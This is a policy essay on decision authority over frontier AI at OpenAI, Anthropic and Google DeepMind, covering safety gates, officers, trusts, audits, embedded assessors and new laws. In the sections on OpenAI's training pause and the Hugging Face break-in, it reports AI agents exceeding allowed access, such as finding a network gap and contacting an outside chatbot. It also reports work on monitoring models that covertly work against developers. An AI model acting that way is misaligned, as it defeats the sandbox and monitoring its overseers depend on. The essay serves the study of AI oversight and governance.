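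In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The Associated Press attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

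This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's internal arrangement can work. People close to a model objected to something it did, and the company held the model back. It is unclear who made the decision. If Altman or a deputy agreed with the researchers, the case shows that leaders can listen, but if the Safety and Security Committee insisted, it shows that the committee's veto has force. The difference matters to any other company deciding whether it needs such a committee.

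The timing also made it easier to refuse, because OpenAI had just been through an embarrassing break-in and could keep selling its existing models. NASA similarly found it easier to bring Starliner home empty because the astronauts could wait for another spacecraft. A stronger test of OpenAI's arrangement would be a delay that lost it a major customer or let a competitor get ahead.

The second training pause began on September 20. During a training task, an AI agent found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added barriers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news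 site 日本時事新聞.

Most of the delay came after a person had started looking. OpenAI has since set its systems to stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to be certain of the danger first. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The cutoff works through the shared computing system, so individual researchers do not have to remember to build a stop button into their programs.

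### Who signs at each gate

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The company says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The process is closer to certification than the old practice of focusing review on the launch, because the people who want to proceed must produce evidence at each stage.

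The first decision is whether to continue training. OpenAI has early guidelines for the safety documentation it wants at this point. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The guidelines describe what a good argument would contain, and OpenAI is still turning them into a formal framework.

That framework will need to name someone who can reject the argument. If the training team's own manager approves the document, the team will have checked its own work, however carefully the document is written. An approver from outside the training run could make the document much more useful, if they have enough time and technical knowledge to find its weak points.

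When a model moves from research to internal deployment, it leaves its isolated environment and may gain access to the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing systems. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. It also tests how easily people can monitor the model, for instance whether an intention to cheat shows up in its written reasoning. The model's hacking and biological safeguards must match those on public products.

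These are substantial tests, but it is harder to find out who judges the results. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Allowing the group to check decisions is much weaker than requiring it to sign them, because a group that chooses which cases to examine could miss a model that everyone wrongly considered routine, as OpenAI had considered the Hugging Face prototype.

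Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes the results and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced while staff were using the model. Outsiders also test its most capable models. Authority for final approval is clearest at this stage. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designated deputy approves the release, and the board committee can block it.

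Authority over a model's release is therefore easier to trace than authority over earlier decisions. For models that can attack other companies' systems during testing, authority over those earlier decisions should be the clearest. OpenAI could fix this without undoing the merger by publishing who must approve each training run and internal deployment, and who can overrule a refusal.

The Safety Advisory Group does have the final word on one smaller matter, which is disagreements over whether OpenAI should publicly disclose an incident. Any employee can propose disclosure, which gives staff a way around a manager who would prefer to keep a failure quiet, if they are willing to use it.

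### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

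The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said the job was to talk to METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

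Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous models has good reasons to control information about them, and a safety researcher who breaks a legitimate rule may still be right that an evaluator needed the information. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared, what permission they had and whether OpenAI punishes similar breaches by other staff.

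The effect on their colleagues depends only partly on who is right. Some of Boeing's certifiers worried about what would happen if they reported pressure, even though they had formal duties to a regulator. OpenAI's researchers work for the company whose models they criticize. If they believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, some will say less, including to the managers and committee members who need the information.

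OpenAI could reduce that fear by having someone outside the research organization review any dismissal of safety staff that involves a dispute over disclosure. The director of Naval Reactors has similar protection, because the Navy cannot dismiss the director on its own. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four outside groups assessing its models on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), so OpenAI's staff will need to know exactly what they are allowed to tell those groups.

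## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: who approves a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff make this decision. Neither company ordinarily needs consent from anyone outside its management, though a trust has power over Anthropic's board.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

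Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees how Anthropic implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, receives reports of violations, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The power to interpret is considerable because Anthropic now relies less on fixed lists of safeguards and more on written arguments that a model is safe enough.

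The post has few of the protections that the law gives the director of Naval Reactors. The policy sets no term of office or special rule on dismissal, and it does not name the officer's boss. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is probably harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but a chief science officer who approves models is judging research they help lead.

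### How a risk report is approved

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its specialists draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Afterward they send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the trust.

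Internal dissent therefore reaches the board in writing, but usually after management has decided. Engineers at Naval Reactors have to explain why they reject a colleague's objection. Anthropic's policy does not require an answer to each objection, and a critic cannot hold up the approval. The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Both have to approve the report, so either should be able to stop it by refusing, but this depends on how freely the officer can refuse the chief executive.

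Wide readership is a further check, because many employees could notice if the public version hid something important. At least 200 receive the complete report, and all staff with regular security clearance get a version with few redactions.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every model, but when it publicly releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already analyzed. Staff may therefore be using a model before outsiders can read about its risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment and another in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude's review may find mistakes, but a model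 can hardly judge its own safety independently.

### What the board and the trust can do

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October for a planned public share offering, the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Anthropic's founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

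Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If his reading of the filing is right, the trust has the most power when the founders disagree among themselves or the employees side with the trustees.

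The trust has no general veto over releases, unlike the board committee at OpenAI. It receives regular briefings, can request an external review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not. The trust can also remove directors, which is a much stronger power but a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week.

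The exception is when a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a risky model is played by the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, so its own adds little danger. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes this as extra oversight for special cases. The rule is sensible, since the argument becomes more convenient as competitors become more reckless. But someone must first decide that the argument played a major role, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy.

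### Reporting a breach

Staff who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record the findings and protect the person who made the report. The board hears about reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

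These protections are better than those Boeing's certifiers had, at least on paper. The company does not have to tell the public how many reports it receives or what they are about, but it has voluntarily disclosed some lapses. In 2024 it said that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

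The process also covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous mistake while following the policy has to comment on the Risk Report or persuade a manager.

### Changes in who decides

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since 2023, and some of the revisions moved power between the board, the trust and management. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This change gave management more flexibility but took away a chance for the board to set the standard before anyone knew the results. The same revision expanded the officer's duties.

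Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. This may be true, but the change also replaces a rule that could have stopped a release with a judgment about whether stopping would help.

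In April 2026 the trust gained its powers over external review. In July Anthropic narrowed access to the complete Risk Reports, which had gone to all staff with regular clearance. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Together, these changes made outside scrutiny somewhat stronger but let fewer employees check the full evidence.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

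One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models improve their successors quickly enough, other dangers could emerge before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, AI's work plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

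Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's example uses "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. If effective scaleup is 9-fold in a normal year, it is 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year.

In its August report, which assessed models as of July 15, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had access to a private version of the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated that the private version's figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective scaleup by about 76 in a year. The public figure was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to 2.

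In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), the evaluators agreed, despite the disagreement, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the assessment's public version and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the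 assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Anthropic reached its decision in stages. When it filed for its share sale on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it admitted that this had happened before and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

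A strength of this threshold is that it lets a company act on a forecast. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would decide too late. But outsiders cannot check forecasts they have not seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

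It is also unclear who made the decision, because Anthropic wrote only that "we" had made a determination. Under the policy, the officer interprets the threshold, and the officer and chief executive approve risk assessments, so both were presumably involved. The public does not know whether either hesitated, whether the board discussed it, or how much METR's findings five days earlier influenced them. Investors, whom a company can face legal trouble for misleading, heard first, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

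The people who judge whether Anthropic has reached the threshold can also propose changes to it. A revision took effect on July 8, a week before the August report's assessment date. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. That explanation is plausible, and the company declared the threshold met under the same wording four months later. Still, the board must approve such changes and only consults the trust about them, so no outsider can block a looser definition.

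### What the declaration changed

Meeting the threshold triggers a list of plans, which Anthropic can carry out without stopping any of its work. The plans include ambitious security projects, systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave, and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from people and models.

Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. But the company declared the threshold met because of the progress it expected, and did not say that any existing model had crossed it. It is therefore unsettled whether the requirement applies now or only when one of the expected models arrives.

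In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. Twice in one year, outsiders found weaknesses in that section after the report had passed internal comments and executive approval.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The plans attached to the threshold do not call for such a pause. The policy commits the company to delays only in particular competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every rival, but allows it to pause at other times.

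The announcement, made in an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some business for safety, but weaker evidence that anyone could make them do so. Pausing general release does not by itself limit the use of new models inside the company, where AI speeds up research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes new laws, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, which would address internal use more directly.

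### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had ended the talks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Evaluators also set lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Under the February 2025 version, a model that triggers an alert needs a response plan. If a model reaches a critical level, Google may make it generally available only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate, a requirement that resembles certification.

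The framework gave three examples of bodies that could approve a response plan, two of them within the laboratory. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which advised on risks from AI that matches human abilities. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran the laboratory's responsibility work, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The third body, the Trust and Compliance Council, belonged to Google as a whole. Google did not explain how the councils vote or who can overrule them.

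The framework listed these bodies after "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so readers could not tell which had to approve a particular plan. Which body approves it matters because the Google-wide council is further from the people building the models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

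Outsiders could learn who approved the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro from its short model card, which Google published about three weeks after making an experimental version available on March 25, 2025. According to the card, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed early safety assessments, then reviewed tests by evaluators outside the development team and made the release decisions, so it had the power to refuse a release.

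A longer technical report followed in June. The model had triggered the alert for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place, as a company should after an early warning. But Google did not publish the plan, name the council that approved it or say whether any member had objected. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its international safety commitments by releasing the model before the safety information. Google said the first version was experimental. If so, the label it chose affected when the public could see the evidence.

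### Comparing the two

Both companies let executives who are responsible for building AI approve their own organization's models. Google's council had the advantage of involving several people in the decision, and it relied on evaluators who did not help develop the model. Anthropic names the two people who must approve, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Its trust is further from the development work than any of Google's councils, but it normally learns of a decision only after management has made it.

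Google's framework had the firmer written rule for refusing a release, because a model at a critical level could not become generally available without an adequate safety case. Anthropic gave up its comparable commitment in February 2026. Anthropic has, however, announced a pause, while Google's 2025 documents describe no refusals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the council objects in private, which is also true of OpenAI's committee.

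Outsiders can check more at Anthropic, though largely on the company's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For the November reviews, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered to its findings.

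Google also gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, the report does not reveal how Google's councils reach decisions.

### Scoring twelve companies' frameworks

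*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which also gave Amazon its low score on challenging management, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Its 65 criteria were based on risk management in other dangerous industries and covered how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying one another. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

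Like Amazon's score, these figures measure only what companies wrote down, and some are now out of date. Anthropic has since strengthened the trust's role in external review, which should help its score on independent oversight, but its February rewrite weakened the link between dangerous capabilities and a duty to pause. OpenAI's second framework also came after the scoring. A new score would need to weigh these changes separately, because a company can show outsiders more of its decisions while making fewer binding promises about what it will decide.

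## Internal audit and outside assessors in AI companies

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approve models that their own organizations built, so their boards need another way to learn whether the approval process works. Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit team for this, a permanent group that examines how the company manages its risks and reports to the board. AI developers have relied more on outside testers, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring some of them inside the company. Internal auditors and outside testers can inform the people who hold a veto, but they rarely hold one themselves.

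### The three lines model

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) builds on the three lines model, a way to divide up the work of managing risk. Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance, although it has critics.

At the invented company, the model refused 94 of every 100 hacking requests when the requirement was 99. The product team is the first line. It built the model and wants to release it, but it is also responsible for managing the risk, so the launch manager has to propose a remedy, such as an extra filter.

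The second line is a risk function that both helps and challenges the product team. Its staff might rerun the tests with the filter on and tell the launch manager that dangerous answers still get through. Depending on the company, it might be able to block the release or only give advice.

Internal auditors are the third line. They might pull the records of the last ten releases and check whether each failed test reached someone authorized to waive it, whether anyone answered the risk function's objections, and whether the promised filters were still running a month after launch. They would report their findings to the board. They would not normally decide whether a model ships, because they would later have to audit that decision.

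Schuett uses "internal audit" only for the function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, though people sometimes use the term for any check a company makes of itself. Under Schuett's definition, a developer's own evaluation team does not qualify, however good its tests are. At OpenAI, the staff who test models report to executives who also run research, so much of the second line (risk oversight) reports to the first (research and development).

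### Schuett's case and its limits

Schuett, who works at GovAI, argues that AI developers need internal auditors because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because the companies did not seem to follow established practice in governing risk. Auditors could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

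The board probably benefits most. Full-time auditors working for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could look for test results that its part-time members do not know to ask for.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits. These studies are weak evidence about AI catastrophes because they concern much more ordinary risks, and because well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors.

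Schuett also concedes that internal audit has limits. It slows work, since engineers have to stop to explain what they are doing. Senior managers can capture it, for example if a chief executive controls the auditors' budget or future careers even though they formally report to the board. It also depends on the ability of individual auditors. An auditor who knows little about reinforcement learning could confirm that every form is signed but miss a reward that teaches the model to cheat.

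### Designing an audit function

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside checks on AI developers mostly covered particular model abilities or computer security. They found little evidence that anyone was checking whether a company's wider governance worked or whether the company followed its own safety framework.

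The first choice is what to audit. Gomez and colleagues distinguish the model, the systems around it, and the governance that controls both. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this distinction is useful. An audit of the model might have revealed that OpenAI's prototype was better at hacking than its makers believed. An audit of the systems could have shown that OpenAI was not monitoring the prototype. An audit of governance would have examined who was allowed to exempt it from monitoring.

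Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around a model's refusals. They also need scarce experts and can delay a release. Audits of systems cover matters such as access controls, logs and incident response, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the necessary skills.

Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting kind because, they argue, companies seldom change who has authority. That seems optimistic for AI developers. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader twice in less than two years, and the second move would have made an earlier audit's description of reporting lines out of date. The Navy repeats its functional audits of shipyards and offices, which are a close equivalent to governance audits.

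The second choice is whether to hire internal auditors, pay an outside firm, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the last arrangement, because the company can let only a few people see its most sensitive material while outsiders add credibility. It would also help with Schuett's concern about auditors' ability, since few professional auditors know how to examine a training run.

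How often to audit is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only once every three releases or so. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. For example, a company might review its board's oversight once a year but check continuously that its monitoring is running.

A company has to decide what auditors may see. Policies and organization charts are easy to share, but they describe only what staff are supposed to do. Auditors can learn what people and models actually did from interviews, incident records, logs and code, but these also contain secrets that a competitor or foreign government would like to steal. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long auditors can see such material, varying the level of access by auditor, or having auditors view it in a secure "clean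 room".

### From testing finished models to working on site

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes arrangements in which outside testers mainly studied early versions of models before release or reviewed the company's methods. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, and no payment depended on the results. But testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and their contracts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, but it could also have used these reviews to block embarrassing findings.

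Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks testing a finished model comes too late. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring.

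On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced the first four groups of what it calls embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of their terms. The groups have different jobs:

- Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would be able to tell.
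- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
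- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is to help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. It also plans to publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might sell itself to OpenAI later.

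OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. In other industries, cool-off periods make people wait before moving between an auditor and its client, so that auditors are less tempted to be lenient with a future employer. A cool-off period would not remove a conflict like Goodfire's, which involves the whole company rather than one person's next job.

### What the assessors can see

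Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also review selected tests, many records of earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

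This access is far more than outsiders normally get, but Transluce stresses that it is not comparable to an employee's. An employee who finds a suspicious test result can ask a colleague about it. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

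OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It is reasonable for the company to want to know who is discussing its most dangerous models with outsiders. But a worried employee may not want the company to know about the conversation, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved communication with METR.

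By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI intended to give (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Chen said the two sides were still talking.

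Apollo set out to test four claims: that training had not rewarded models for undermining their developers, that models did not do so in demanding tests, that they had not done so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could examine part of the first claim and would have little evidence on how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. The arrangement has a weakness whichever side is right, because Chen runs the research that Apollo is supposed to assess and also publicly defended the limits on its access.

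### What they can publish

Transluce controls what it writes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This is a serious restriction because studying models before release is one of the main reasons for working inside a company.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing misunderstandings or rumors, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of a report by declining to confirm it when Apollo has no other evidence.

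In return, Transluce and Apollo can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. METR had a similar right when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms are a clear improvement on those OpenAI described in 2025, which required the company's approval before publication.

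Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report is published. This delay is sensible if the report describes a way to break into OpenAI's computers, but it would be harder to justify if the public learned of a model's dangerous tendency only after its release.

### Why this is not embedded authority

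OpenAI calls these outsiders "embedded", but they do not have the kind of embedded authority that Boeing's certifiers have. They answer to their own organizations instead of the managers of the teams they examine, and they investigate and report while OpenAI makes the decisions. They are closer to compliance auditors, although compliance auditors normally have firm requirements to check and more freedom to choose what they inspect.

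Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. The work OpenAI describes for the other three groups is also limited to investigation and advice. Naval Reactors, by contrast, lets its resident inspectors halt an unsafe operation at a shipyard.

If Transluce, an outside assessor, disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go from its contact at the company to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings.

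This may prove the most useful part of the agreement, but six weeks of work on selected tests will give its members only a little of what they need. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI could address the last problem by committing to a rule for what happens when an assessor reports a serious danger, such as requiring the committee to give written reasons before allowing the work to continue.

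### What the law requires

OpenAI can change or end its pilot, so stronger obligations have to come from law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires signatories to assign and document responsibility for assessing how well they manage severe risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. This is close to internal audit, although each company decides who does the work and how.

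California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. A framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of outside assessors, but the company decides how to arrange both. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

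These laws make it easier to compare a company's conduct with its promises, but they leave most of the checking to journalists, regulators and employees. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

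Connecticut has enacted a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five private verification organizations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that a certificate from one of them would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Companies would therefore have a reason to seek certification.

Proposals in Congress would do more, but none had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations, which would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised version sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models.

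The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Like OpenAI's assessors, they would work close to the models, but answer to the government. The draft would also let the government block a dangerous model, so evaluators could warn someone outside the company who has the authority to act.

### Who should choose and pay the checkers

The main objection to private verification is that a developer would usually choose and pay the organization that certifies it. AI Frontiers argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. A verifier that fails a client's model may lose the client, and other developers will notice.

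Supporters of private verification reply that government is poorly placed to do the job, because legislators and agencies understand the technology less well than the companies do and fixed rules go out of date. Gillian Hadfield, a leading advocate, proposes "regulatory markets" in which licensed private regulators compete while the government sets the safety outcomes. According to Faisal, OpenAI also argues against government-led oversight, on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models.

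The concern about expertise is serious. The FAA had too few experienced engineers to check Boeing's work closely, and AI changes faster than aircraft do. But competition among verifiers improves safety only if someone rewards the strict ones. When developers are the customers, a verifier can win business by asking fewer questions. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but recognizing leniency would require some of the expertise it supposedly lacks.

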